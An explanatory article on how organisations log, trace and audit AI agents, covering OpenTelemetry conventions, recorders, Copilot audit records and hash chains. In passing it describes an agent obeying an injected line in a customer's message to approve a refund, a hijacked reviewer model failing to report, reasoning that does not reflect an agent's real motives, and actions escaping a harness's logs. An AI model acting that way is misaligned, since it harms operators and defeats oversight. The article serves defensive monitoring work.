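# Agent observability and agent registries: how organisations record what AI agents do, why they do it, and which version did it

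## What it means to observe an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records, write code and hand work to other agents. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. Observability is how well someone outside a system can tell from its records what it did and why. An agent registry is an organisation's maintained list of its agents, with the owner, permissions, status and version of each. Both ideas come from running ordinary software, but they are harder to apply to agents because of how agents work.

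### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model answers the user without requesting a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Many models also write out some reasoning before they call a tool, and the harness adds that text to the prompt too.

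Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports this to the user. The important decision comes after the agent reads the two files and before it makes the edit.

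An ordinary software log is a series of timestamped messages. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for such records, gives a typical example in its *Observability primer*. The sample line contains a time, a process number, an identifier and the fact that somebody requested a website's home page. A log of this kind for the coding run would show a command, two files opened, one file changed and the command run again, but not why the agent changed one line and left the next alone.

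This gap does little harm in a conventional program, because the source code contains the reason for each step. An engineer who finds an error in the log can find the branch the program took and read the condition. An agent's harness also has source code, but that code doesn't specify the next step, which the model computes from the whole prompt. The same prompt can lead to a different step on another day.

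Ordinary logs make technical faults easy to find, but actions that run without error and should not have happened are harder to find. When one agent in a refund pipeline leaves out a field that the payment system requires, the log shows that the request was rejected and which field was missing. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that are harder to detect. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no other. Every tool call returns a success code, so a program that scans logs for errors finds nothing. In the second, an agent that handles expense claims reads a receipt, classifies it, checks the policy and submits the claim. Each step completes normally, but the agent has classified a receipt for a sightseeing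 tour as a conference activity.

### Observability, monitoring and auditing

O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a chapter from a textbook for software engineers, traces the word observability to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who used it in 1960 for how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. The idea can be defined exactly for linear systems. Suppose the state x is a list of n numbers that changes by the rule x(t+1) = A·x(t), and the instruments show y(t) = C·x(t). The system is observable exactly when the readings over time determine all n numbers. This is equivalent to the matrix made by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ having rank n.

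The state of a train moving at constant speed, for example, is its position and its speed. An instrument that shows only position is enough to determine both, since two readings a second apart give the speed. An instrument that shows only speed never reveals the position, however long one watches, because two trains moving at the same speed a hundred miles apart produce identical readings.

That last case is the useful one for agents. If an agent can make the same tool call for two different reasons, and the records are identical either way, then studying them can't reveal which reason it had. The analogy is loose, because nobody writes down A and C for a deployed language model, and observability in software is much less mathematical.

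In software, engineers usually work with three kinds of data. Metrics are numbers summarised over a period, such as an error rate. Logs are the timestamped messages already described. A trace follows one request from start to finish and consists of spans, each a timed step with a pointer to the step that started it. For an agent, the trace is the linked record of one run. Some vendors define observability as having these three "pillars". The O'Reilly text, whose writers acknowledge that they sell such tools themselves, rejects that definition. Its test is whether an engineer can explain a state that nobody has seen before without writing new code to do it. That seems the right test for agents too, since almost every run produces a text that nobody has seen before.

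Monitoring is narrower than observability. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, from a Google research programme on how companies deliver software, describes monitoring as based on predefined sets of metrics or logs, and observability as the search for patterns not defined in advance. Auditing examines what has already happened. The *audit* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an independent examination of records and activities to check that controls work and that people have followed policy. Auditors work from an audit trail, which according to NIST's *audit trail* entry must be complete enough to reconstruct a sequence of events from beginning to end.

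Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds. The shop monitors the agent if it sets an alarm for any hour in which refunds exceed $5,000. It audits the agent if it compares every refund made in July with the written policy. Then an employee notices that incorrect refunds cluster on Thursdays and wants to know what those runs had in common. Neither the alarm nor the audit was designed to answer that question, so the shop can answer it only if the agent is observable enough.

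The timing of a check also matters, because some actions cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues built 32 small workflows, such as order processing, and ran each three times. They planted a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. When the agent got help only after a run had ended badly, the final result was correct in 99% of runs, but only 50% of runs were free of unsafe actions along the way. That share rose to 87.5% when a detector watched each run and interrupted it at a high-confidence sign of trouble. The detector caught all 72 planted mistakes and raised no false alarms, but because the researchers had designed the mistakes, this is weak evidence of how it would handle unanticipated faults.

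### Four questions for an operator

For any action an agent takes, an operator should be able to say what the agent did, why it did it, which agent it was, who owns it, and which version was running.

A customer writes to the shop that a coffee machine broke 45 days after purchase. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days. The agent looks up the order, opens the refund policy, calls the payment tool and sends the customer $240. The payment goes through, so no error appears anywhere.

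If the shop has no record of the agent's actions, it learns of the refund from its bank statement. The shop cannot tell whether the agent also sent a voucher or changed the purchase date on the order to make the claim qualify.

Suppose the shop has a list of the agent's actions but not the reasons for them. The agent may have opened an old copy of the policy that allowed 60 days, got the date arithmetic wrong, or followed a line in the customer's message telling it to approve the claim, as though the shop had written it. The shop would fix the first problem by deleting the old page and the second by giving the agent a date calculator. The third is an attack, and other customers may already be copying it. All three end in the same call to the payment tool, so that call alone doesn't show which one happened.

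The shop then discovers that it has three agents that can issue refunds: one in the chat window, one that answers e-mail, and one that somebody in finance built for a busy season. All three use the same account in the payment system, so the record shows only that "the refund service" paid $240. Nobody knows which agent to switch off, and the person who built the third one has left the company.

The support team rewrote the agent's instructions on the afternoon of the refund, so the shop also needs a record of which version of the instructions the agent was using at the time of the refund. Without that record, the shop cannot tell whether the rewrite caused the mistake or fixed it, list the other customers the faulty version served, or rerun the case under the same conditions to test an explanation.

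The model's name is not enough to identify which version of an agent ran. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model, such as added memory, reusable written procedures and tighter control over tools. Changes to the harness can also make an agent worse, and the model's name stays the same either way. Bolin notes that some outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation, so the version can change even during a run.

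### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

People were asking for such records before agents could do much. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, sets out seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, several of which concern records. It recommends that operators give users a ledger of the agent's actions and show the agent's written reasoning next to it. Keeping a ledger slows the agent less than asking a person to approve each step. Because few people would have time to read all this, a second AI system could review it. The paper also suggests giving each running agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, that would lead back to the responsible user.

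The white paper acknowledged that a reviewing model as large as the agent's own could double the computing bill. It also noted that a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the reviewer when it reads the same text, so the incident would go unreported. The paper left open whether operators should have to disclose reasoning at all.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) develops similar ideas into three kinds of measure: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could be as simple as a header on each request that an agent sends to another company's system. It could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's underlying model, its tools and permissions, and the people or firms responsible for it. If several people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the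 agent's card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

Chan and colleagues pointed out that real-time monitoring does not require storing anything. A messaging app can delete an abusive message immediately without keeping a copy of the chat, and some cloud providers already sold language models on such terms to business customers worried about confidentiality. A company can therefore monitor its agents well and still have no records to audit. To provide those records, they suggested logs from both the company running the agent, which sees how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the tool's provider, which sees what the agent does to the tool. Logging reduces privacy, because when an agent does much of a person's work, its logs also record much of what that person does. They offered the measures as options that needed more study and did not call for their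 immediate adoption.

Of the four questions, the 2024 scheme is strongest on what happened and which agent did it. It covers versions through the card, but an operator would have to keep every dated card to have a history. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could also note changes such as updates to the model's weights. They deliberately claim little about why an agent took a particular action. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and distinguish it from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why a system produced a given output. Logs of an agent's internal reasoning are among the things they consider worth keeping, but they don't promise that these logs would explain its actions.

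### Records that exist and records that people can interpret

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which human employees do not do. Visibility is still limited, partly because agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot match, so an organisation can easily have records it is unable to use.

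Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that agents could produce thousands of words of reasoning for a single action, more than a user could follow. The operator may also hold the reasoning in a form that only the model's supplier can read. In Bolin's example from Codex, each piece of reasoning consists of a short summary in plain English and a block of encrypted text. The operator's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it so that the model can continue. This lets OpenAI serve customers who do not want it to keep their data, but an operator with a complete file of the run can read only the summary of the reasoning. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history in the prompt with a shorter list that also includes an encrypted item, so the later steps of a long run can depend on material that the operator cannot inspect.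 In Anthropic's toolkit, a setting determines whether the developer receives the text of the model's reasoning.

Even when an agent's reasoning is readable, it may not reflect what led to the action. Shavit and colleagues cited early signs that it sometimes does not. They also ruled out asking the agent to explain itself later, because it is likely to make up a plausible story. An operator who wants any evidence of the agent's reasons therefore has to collect it while the agent is running.

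## OpenTelemetry: a common format for recording what agents do

One run of an agent can pass through a supplier's model, a framework for building agents, the operator's own tools and another company's monitoring product. These can contribute to a single trace only if they all record data in the same format. OpenTelemetry publishes such a format. It includes a protocol, OTLP, for sending records between programs, and a set of "semantic conventions" that fix the names used in those records. For example, the conventions use `gen_ai.request.model` for the model. Without an agreed name, one program might write `model` and another `llm_name`, and a search for the first would miss the second.

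### How a trace is built

When a request arrives, the software creates a trace identifier, a long random number, and attaches it to every record it writes for that request. It records each step as a span, which has its own identifier, a start time, an end time and a status that shows whether the step failed. Every span except the first in a trace also has the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. Spans also have attributes, which are pairs of a name and a value, such as `gen_ai.request.model` and `gpt-4`.

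A monitoring product uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree, even if they arrive out of order or from different machines. This works only if each program passes the trace identifier on to the next. If a tool drops the identifier, its spans appear as a separate trace with no visible connection to the agent.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every attribute a requirement level. Software must always include required attributes, and must include conditionally required ones when a condition holds, usually that the value is available. It should normally include recommended attributes, and it leaves out opt-in attributes unless the operator asks for them.

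### Five operations and their attributes

The conventions define a span for each of the main things agent software does. Two documents cover the five operations in the table: the one on model calls and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Operation | Example of a span name | Main attributes | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an agent | `create_agent Math Tutor` | provider; the agent's identifier, name, description and version; model | system instructions |
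| Invoke an agent | `invoke_agent Math Tutor` | the same, plus conversation identifier, data source and token counts | system instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
| Invoke a workflow | `invoke_workflow customer_support_pipeline` | workflow name | messages in and out |
| Call a model | `chat gpt-4` | provider; model requested and model that answered; settings such as temperature; token counts; why the model stopped | system instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
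| Execute a tool | `execute_tool get_weather` | tool name, type and description; identifier of the call | arguments and result |

For each model call, the software records both the model it requested and the model that produced the response. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request is for `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`, a dated release. The second name is more useful for a history of versions, because a supplier can change which release it serves under the first. The provider's name is less reliable, because many companies offer models through an interface that OpenAI designed, and a program that connects to one of them may record the wrong company.

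The format also needs rules for counting tokens, the words or parts of words by which suppliers measure and charge for text. The count of input tokens should include any that the supplier had already stored from an earlier request, but some suppliers report those separately, so the software has to add them. If one program adds them and another does not, the two will record different totals in the same field.

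Tool spans depend heavily on the operator's own developers. Libraries can record many tool calls automatically, but an operator's code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to write the spans for those calls themselves. If nobody has set up recording for a tool, its calls produce no spans.

OpenTelemetry's span for creating an agent mostly applies to remote services, where creating an agent means sending a request. An agent defined in ordinary program code may have no such span, so an operator can't rely on these spans for a full list of its agents. The span for invoking an agent covers a whole run and has two variants, one for agents that run on a remote service and one for agents that run inside the operator's own program.

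In these conventions, a workflow is a process that coordinates several agents. Workflow spans have a name but, unlike agent spans, no version attribute. An operator who wants to know which combination of agents, models and instructions ran has to add a custom attribute. The same design can also produce different spans in different frameworks. CrewAI treats a group of agents as a separate kind of object, so its runs should produce a workflow span. Google's ADK uses an agent to direct the others, so its runs produce only agent spans.

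### Why the text is off by default

Recording the instructions, the messages, and the arguments and results of each tool call is opt-in, although these are most of what an investigator would want to read. Such text is often sensitive and large, according to OpenTelemetry. Storing it can be expensive, conflict with regulation, and expose customers' messages to engineers who only needed to see response times.

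An operator who opts in can store the text in two ways. Software can write it directly onto the spans, which suits testing before release, where volumes are small and privacy rules may not apply. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and leaving only a reference on the span. The operator can then let engineers see every trace but allow only investigators to open the messages. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not specified a common format for these references, so one company's monitoring product might not follow references that another company's software wrote.

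Opting in does not guarantee that the full text is stored. Messages can exceed a monitoring product's size limits, and the conventions allow software to shorten or filter them. The operator can also supply a function that edits the text before storage, for example to remove card numbers. An investigator should find out whether the text was shortened, filtered or edited before treating it as what the model read.

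An older version of the rules, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts and completions by default, as long as developers could turn the capture off. Under the current rule, operators have to opt in. They need to decide whether to do so before anything goes wrong, because the text of a run can't be captured after it has ended.

### The refund as a trace

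In one example, a shop's agent refunds $240 for a coffee machine 45 days after purchase, despite a 30-day refund policy. The shop follows the OpenTelemetry conventions and has left text recording switched off. The model first requests two tools at once, one to look up the order and one to open the refund policy. It then requests the payment.

| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
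| A. `invoke_agent refund-chat` | none | 0.0 s | 7.5 s | agent version `2026-07-01`; conversation identifier |
| B. `chat` | A | 0.0 s | 1.9 s | 1,200 tokens in, 60 out |
| C. `execute_tool look_up_order` | A | 1.9 s | 0.2 s | identifier of the call |
| D. `execute_tool open_refund_policy` | A | 1.9 s | 0.1 s | identifier of the call |
| E. `chat` | A | 2.1 s | 3.1 s | 2,900 tokens in, 640 out |
| F. `execute_tool issue_refund` | A | 5.2 s | 0.8 s | identifier of the call; no error |

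One more model call follows, in which the agent writes its reply to the customer.

Unlike the bank statement, this trace shows that the agent checked the order and opened the policy before it paid. The trace has no span for sending a voucher or changing the purchase date, so the agent did neither, provided the shop records every tool call. The name `refund-chat` also distinguishes this agent from the other two that share its payment account, if their builders gave all three different names. The trace doesn't identify the agent's owner, because the conventions have no attribute for one.

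Neither the $240 nor the order number appears in the trace, because both are arguments of the payment tool. To find out which customer got the money, an employee would have to match the time of span F against the payment company's records.

The version on span A is whatever text the developers put there. If the support team rewrites the instructions in the afternoon but leaves the label at `2026-07-01`, runs before and after the rewrite carry the same version. Recording the system instructions would reveal the change, but the attribute for them is also opt-in.

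The decision to pay happened in span E, and the trace shows how long it took and how much text went in and out. Version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, according to Greptime (2026), a database company that has followed each release. The shop might therefore learn that the model wrote 590 tokens of reasoning before it paid, without seeing any of them.

If the text is switched on, the shop can narrow down the cause. The result of span D contains the policy that the agent read. If it allows 60 days, the agent opened the old copy, which probably explains the payment. If it allows 30, the remaining possibilities are that the agent made a mistake in the date arithmetic or that the customer's message contained a line telling it to approve the claim. The recorded messages show whether such a line exists. Even if it does, the shop can't be sure that it caused the payment,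 because the agent could have miscounted the days anyway. Any reasoning that the supplier returns might help the shop choose between the two explanations, but only to the extent that it reflects what led to the payment.

The text would also link the model's requests to the tools more reliably. Every later span in this trace has A as its parent, so the tree does not show which model call asked for the refund. The tool call's identifier does show this, but on the model's side it appears only inside the messages. Without the messages, the shop has to infer the link from timing, which is easy in a run of seven steps but harder when an agent has a dozen tools running at once.

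Neither setting records whether the agent had permission. Suppose the shop lets agents pay up to $100 without approval. Span F would look the same whether a supervisor had approved the larger sum, the payment tool had failed to check the limit, or nobody had entered the limit into the system. The conventions for a tool call have no attribute for the credential the agent used, the rule that allowed the action or the person who approved it. The shop can add its own attributes, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

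There may also be no trace to examine. Operators often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and some suppliers charge by the amount recorded. Cloudflare, which runs websites and agents for other firms, counts every span as one event for pricing, including spans that its display of agent runs does not show (InfoQ, 2026). If the shop keeps one trace in ten, it will have no trace for about nine refunds in ten. Sampling does little harm to an estimate of average response time, but it makes the traces unsuitable as an audit log.

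### Recording from inside the agent's software

The spans in the refund example come from inside the agent's software, where the harness or a library attached to it records each call. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes one such recorder, a Python package of the same name that replaces the agent's public methods with wrappers when the program starts. On each call, the wrapper writes a "start" record with a summary of the arguments and then runs the original method. If the result includes a marked section of reasoning, the wrapper removes that section, logs it separately and passes on the rest. It finishes with a "complete" record containing the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an "error" record and passes the error on.

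AgentTrace produces three kinds of record. Operational records cover the agent's method calls, with their arguments, results and timing. Cognitive records contain prompts, the model's responses, and any reasoning, plans or confidence estimates that the software can extract from them. Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. For the refund, these would be the call to the refund method, the model's text before that call, and the web request to the payment company. All three carry the same trace identifier, so an investigator can match them.

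The cognitive records are only as good as the text the model's supplier returns. If a supplier sends a short summary and an encrypted block, as OpenAI does in Bolin's Codex example, AgentTrace could log only the summary.

AlSayyad and colleagues also decided that a logging failure should never stop the agent. If AgentTrace cannot send its records to a monitoring product, it writes them to a local file. That is sensible for an assistant that answers questions, but an operator whose agent pays out money might prefer a refund to fail rather than go unrecorded. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements, so its claim that the overhead is minimal is untested.

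A recorder of this type records only what passes through the code it is attached to. Suppose a coding agent runs a script that builds a program. The tool span shows the command and whether it succeeded. If the script also reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server, the harness has no record of that, because the script runs as a separate program.

### Recording at the boundary

An operator can instead record at a point that the agent's actions have to cross, such as the operating system, the network or a gateway that all tool calls pass through. AgentSight, a research system from 2025, records at the operating system level. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, explains that AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the core of the operating system. AgentSight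 places some of these programs where software encrypts its network traffic, so it can read what the agent sends to the model and what comes back. It places others where programs ask the operating system to do things such as open a file, so a recorder of this type would record the script reading the password file. The agent's developers do not have to change anything.

A recorder outside the agent's software has more trouble connecting such an event to the agent's work. AlSayyad and colleagues object that these methods do little to link what an agent infers to what the system then executes. If one server is handling forty customer conversations, the recorder captures forty streams of text and a series of payment requests, and must match each request to a conversation. Installing the recorder also requires control of the machine, which the operator lacks when an agent runs on its supplier's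 servers.

A gateway is better placed to record permissions, because it can be the program that checks them. The survey describes a system by Mishra and colleagues that intercepts calls at a gateway shared by several agents and tools. The system links each action to the agent that delegated it and to its authorisation. In the refund case, a gateway could record that the payment was over the $100 limit and that a named supervisor had approved it. It would not record anything that stays inside the agent's own program. For example, if the refund policy were part of the standing instructions, the agent could consult it without making a call through the gateway.

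Each method covers much of what the other misses, so an operator with a lot at stake has good reason to use both. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, most research systems record from inside the agent's software, and only a few also observe it from outside.

### What research systems record

The survey, dated November 2026, covers 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It compares 16 systems that produce logs against ten criteria. Three concern where the system records: whole runs, individual calls to models or tools, and communication between agents or components. Five concern what it records: the context of the run, inputs and results, runtime measurements such as timing and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two concern how it records: from inside the software or at the boundary.

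The definitions are strict. A system that records only the time and status of a call does not meet the criterion for inputs and results. Prompts, responses and actions count as reasoning only if the record also includes an explicit plan or rationale. Permission information means the information that determines whether an action is allowed, so an agent's identity does not count.

By these definitions, the refund trace with text recording turned off covers the run, the individual calls and the runtime measurements, but not the inputs and results, the reasoning or the permissions. Turning text recording on adds the inputs and results, and perhaps some reasoning, but not the permissions.

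Wang, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of the research. Systems commonly record inputs, outputs, timing and context, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. They say this is because software can observe a call and its result directly, whereas somebody has to make the reasoning or permission available and attach it to the action. They cite AgentTrace and a system by Vispute and colleagues as examples that record reasoning. For permissions, they cite the gateway by Mishra and colleagues and two others. One of these, by Kaptein and colleagues, keeps agents' identities and the path of the run so that a policy check can use them. This helps in deciding whether to allow an action, but it falls short of recording the permission that the action relied on.

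If a log doesn't include an agent's reasoning, software can try to reconstruct it afterwards. Watson, another system in the survey, does this from the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent didn't write the reconstruction, so an operator who stores it should label it as a guess.

Records of communication between agents are also patchy. One agent's log may show that it sent a task and another's that it received one, with no way to tell whether the tasks are the same. To link the two log entries, the record must identify both agents and their relationship, but systems don't consistently keep that information.

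These findings describe research systems. The survey left out industrial documentation without enough technical and experimental detail, so it is a poor guide to how many companies record permissions. It also checked only whether a system records a type of information, not how complete or accurate that information is.

### Where the standard stands

Sources disagree about whether the conventions are finished. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists the main attributes of a model call as stable or nearly stable. Stability matters to operators because the project would then avoid changes that break their existing searches and alarms.

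OpenTelemetry's own documentation contradicts OpenObserve on this. In the April 2026 version, every AI-specific attribute has the status "Development". The few stable attributes, such as error type and server address, come from OpenTelemetry's general software conventions. A later notice, *Moved*, announces that the AI conventions now have their own repository and does not mention a change of status. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and adds that, as of 21 August, the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release.

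Descriptions of the conventions can also be out of date. An article about them on Business Tech Navigator, a trade website, shows a tree with `gen_ai.system` as the top span. But `gen_ai.system` was an attribute rather than a span, and according to Greptime, version 1.37 had already replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

Because the conventions are unfinished, changes like this replacement can make traces inconsistent. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry's guidance is that software using version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names unless somebody changes a setting. Two programs can therefore follow the conventions but record the supplier's name under different attributes. A shop comparing its July traces with its November ones may have to search for both attributes.

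Companies have already adopted the format. InfoQ reported in August 2026 that Cloudflare's agent traces use the AI conventions for their attributes. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to export a whole Agentforce agent session, including messages, model calls, actions and user feedback. Salesforce promises that the output conforms to OTLP, so other companies' products can receive it, but OTLP conformance doesn't guarantee that the attributes have the standard names.

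Anthropic followed on 14 October 2026, when *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) announced traces from three sources: the interface developers use to call its Claude models, the programming libraries for that interface, and Managed Agents, its service for running agents for customers. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) described the feature as a public beta that sends traces to the monitoring tools developers already use. In early November, Anthropic added MLflow, a product from the data company Databricks, as a destination, according to *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026). The export is most valuable for Managed Agents, because Anthropic runs the software and operators cannot easily attach their own recorder.

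Anthropic says the data exported from agents built with its Agent SDK can show an operator which tools the agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can produce traces that link each user's prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed. This tracing is off by default, and an operator has to change two settings to turn it on.

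## Microsoft 365 Copilot: what an audit record holds and can omit

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search and summarise the files its user has permission to open. If an organisation has auditing turned on, Microsoft automatically records Copilot's exchanges in an audit log. Administrators can search the log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, to check who used Copilot, when and on which files.

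### The contents of one record

Suppose an employee called Maria asks Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet of salaries. One audit record usually covers both her prompt and Copilot's response. The table lists the record's main fields from Microsoft's documentation.

| Subject | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| The user | Maria's user ID, the time and her region |
| The setting | the host application, such as Word or Teams, and the document, chat or meeting she was using |
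| The files | each file's name, identifier and address; whether Copilot read, created or modified it; whether that succeeded; any policy that blocked it |
| Sensitivity | the identifier of the file's sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" |
| The software | the agent's name, identifier and version; the model's name and version; any plugins, including web search |
| The conversation | an identifier for each message, and a flag for suspected attempts to get round Copilot's restrictions |

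None of these fields contains the model's reasoning, so the record can't explain why Copilot chose one file over another.

An empty list of files is also hard to interpret. Microsoft's sample record for Copilot in Word, from December 2023, has an empty list, although another field contains the address of a document. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* told administrators that the list had always been empty for Copilot in meetings, even though Copilot answers questions from the meeting's transcript. An update in March 2024 added a link to the recording. An auditor reading an older record could easily have concluded that Copilot had used no file.

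### Access without content

The text of Maria's prompt and Copilot's answer is stored in a hidden folder in her mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a 2026 post by davidrobbins of Microsoft, explains that investigators have to retrieve it with eDiscovery, a set of tools for finding and preserving material for legal cases. They can use the user and time in the audit record to search the mailbox.

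This separation lets a security team look for unusual access without reading what employees ask, and it protects privacy much as OpenTelemetry's opt-in rule for message text does. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, adds in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that if the log contained prompts, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could collect confidential data from across the company. The separation is imperfect, because a file name such as "Plant closure, draft 3" reveals a good deal by itself.

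The disadvantage is that investigators depend on two stores with separate deletion rules. In Microsoft's example, a policy keeps messages for 30 days. If a user deletes a chat on day 10, investigators can still find it until the 30 days end, and the system usually erases it within about a week after that. A legal hold stops the erasure. Once the text is gone, the audit record can still show that Copilot read the salary file for Maria, but not whether its answer quoted one salary or all of them.

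Fuller records also carry a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave. If records show which files Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant, even if Copilot opened them only briefly.

### The 2025 gap and the dispute over disclosure

Until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, Copilot sometimes accessed files without leaving a reference to them in the audit record. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported the fault in July and described what followed in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

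Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers had to act. Microsoft then explained that it had rated this flaw "important", which is below "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem.

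Korman accepted that an "important" rating meant no CVE under Microsoft's policy, but objected to the policy. The CVE catalogue's rules, which Microsoft's 2024 post quotes, call for an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act or assess their risk. An automatic fix corrects future records but doesn't restore the references missing from old ones. A hospital that uses the log to show who saw patients' files would have to reconsider what its older records prove, but can't if nobody tells it about the gap.

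Korman's objection is stronger than Microsoft's reason, which concerns only protection from then on. Disclosure would also have made little extra work for customers, because the 2024 post had introduced a way to mark CVEs that require no action, so uninterested customers could filter them out.

The scale of the gap is unclear. Korman thought that ordinary use could cause it and that most customers' logs were probably incomplete, but gave no count. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, pointed out errors in this logging at a security conference in August 2024, so the gap may have lasted a year or more. After the repair, Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot and found that the files appeared in the record.

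### What a hash chain can detect

Engineers often protect a log from later changes with a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value of fixed length. In a chain, each entry stores

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)),

where r(i) is the record, H is the hash function and h(i−1) is the value stored with the previous entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h(0).

A toy function shows how this works. Let h(0) be 1, and let H multiply the previous value by 7, add the new record and keep the last three digits. Suppose a shop's agent records refunds of $240, $35 and $80, and somebody later changes the first record to $40.

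| Record | Original calculation | Stored value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | 7 × 1 + 240 = 247 | 247 | 047 |
| $35 | 7 × 247 + 35 = 1,764 | 764 | 364 |
| $80 | 7 × 764 + 80 = 5,428 | 428 | 628 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 047 for the first entry, but the log has 247. If the culprit also changes the stored value to 047, the second entry no longer matches, and the same problem repeats for every later entry. The toy function is easy to cheat because a refund of $1,240 also gives 247. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same value.

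Somebody who controls the storage can still change the first record and recalculate all three values, producing a consistent chain that ends in 628. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI-assisted work, acknowledges this weakness and suggests sending the latest value to an outside party. If the shop had sent 428 to its auditor that evening, the two values would not match. The auditor's copy would also reveal a shortened log. Without it, someone could delete the $80 refund, and the remaining two entries would still verify.

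Few agent systems have even this much protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

### Integrity and completeness

A hash chain is evidence that a log has integrity (nobody has altered its entries), but not that it is complete (every relevant event has an entry).

Suppose the shop's agent also paid out $500 between the second and third refunds, and the software never recorded it. The log would still contain only $240, $35 and $80, and the chain would still end in 428. The auditor's copy is also 428, so checking the chain can't show whether the $500 was paid.

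Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this. The proof assumes that an agent and the team running it write their own log and can leave actions out. It compares any history in which every action followed the policy with the same history plus one forbidden action that the log omits. Both histories produce the same log, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict therefore can't confirm that the agent always followed the policy. Signatures and outside copies of the chain don't change this, because they cover only what somebody wrote.

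The Copilot gap was a variant of this problem, in which an audit record could exist but lack the reference to a file. A hash chain would have revealed later changes to that record, but not the missing reference.

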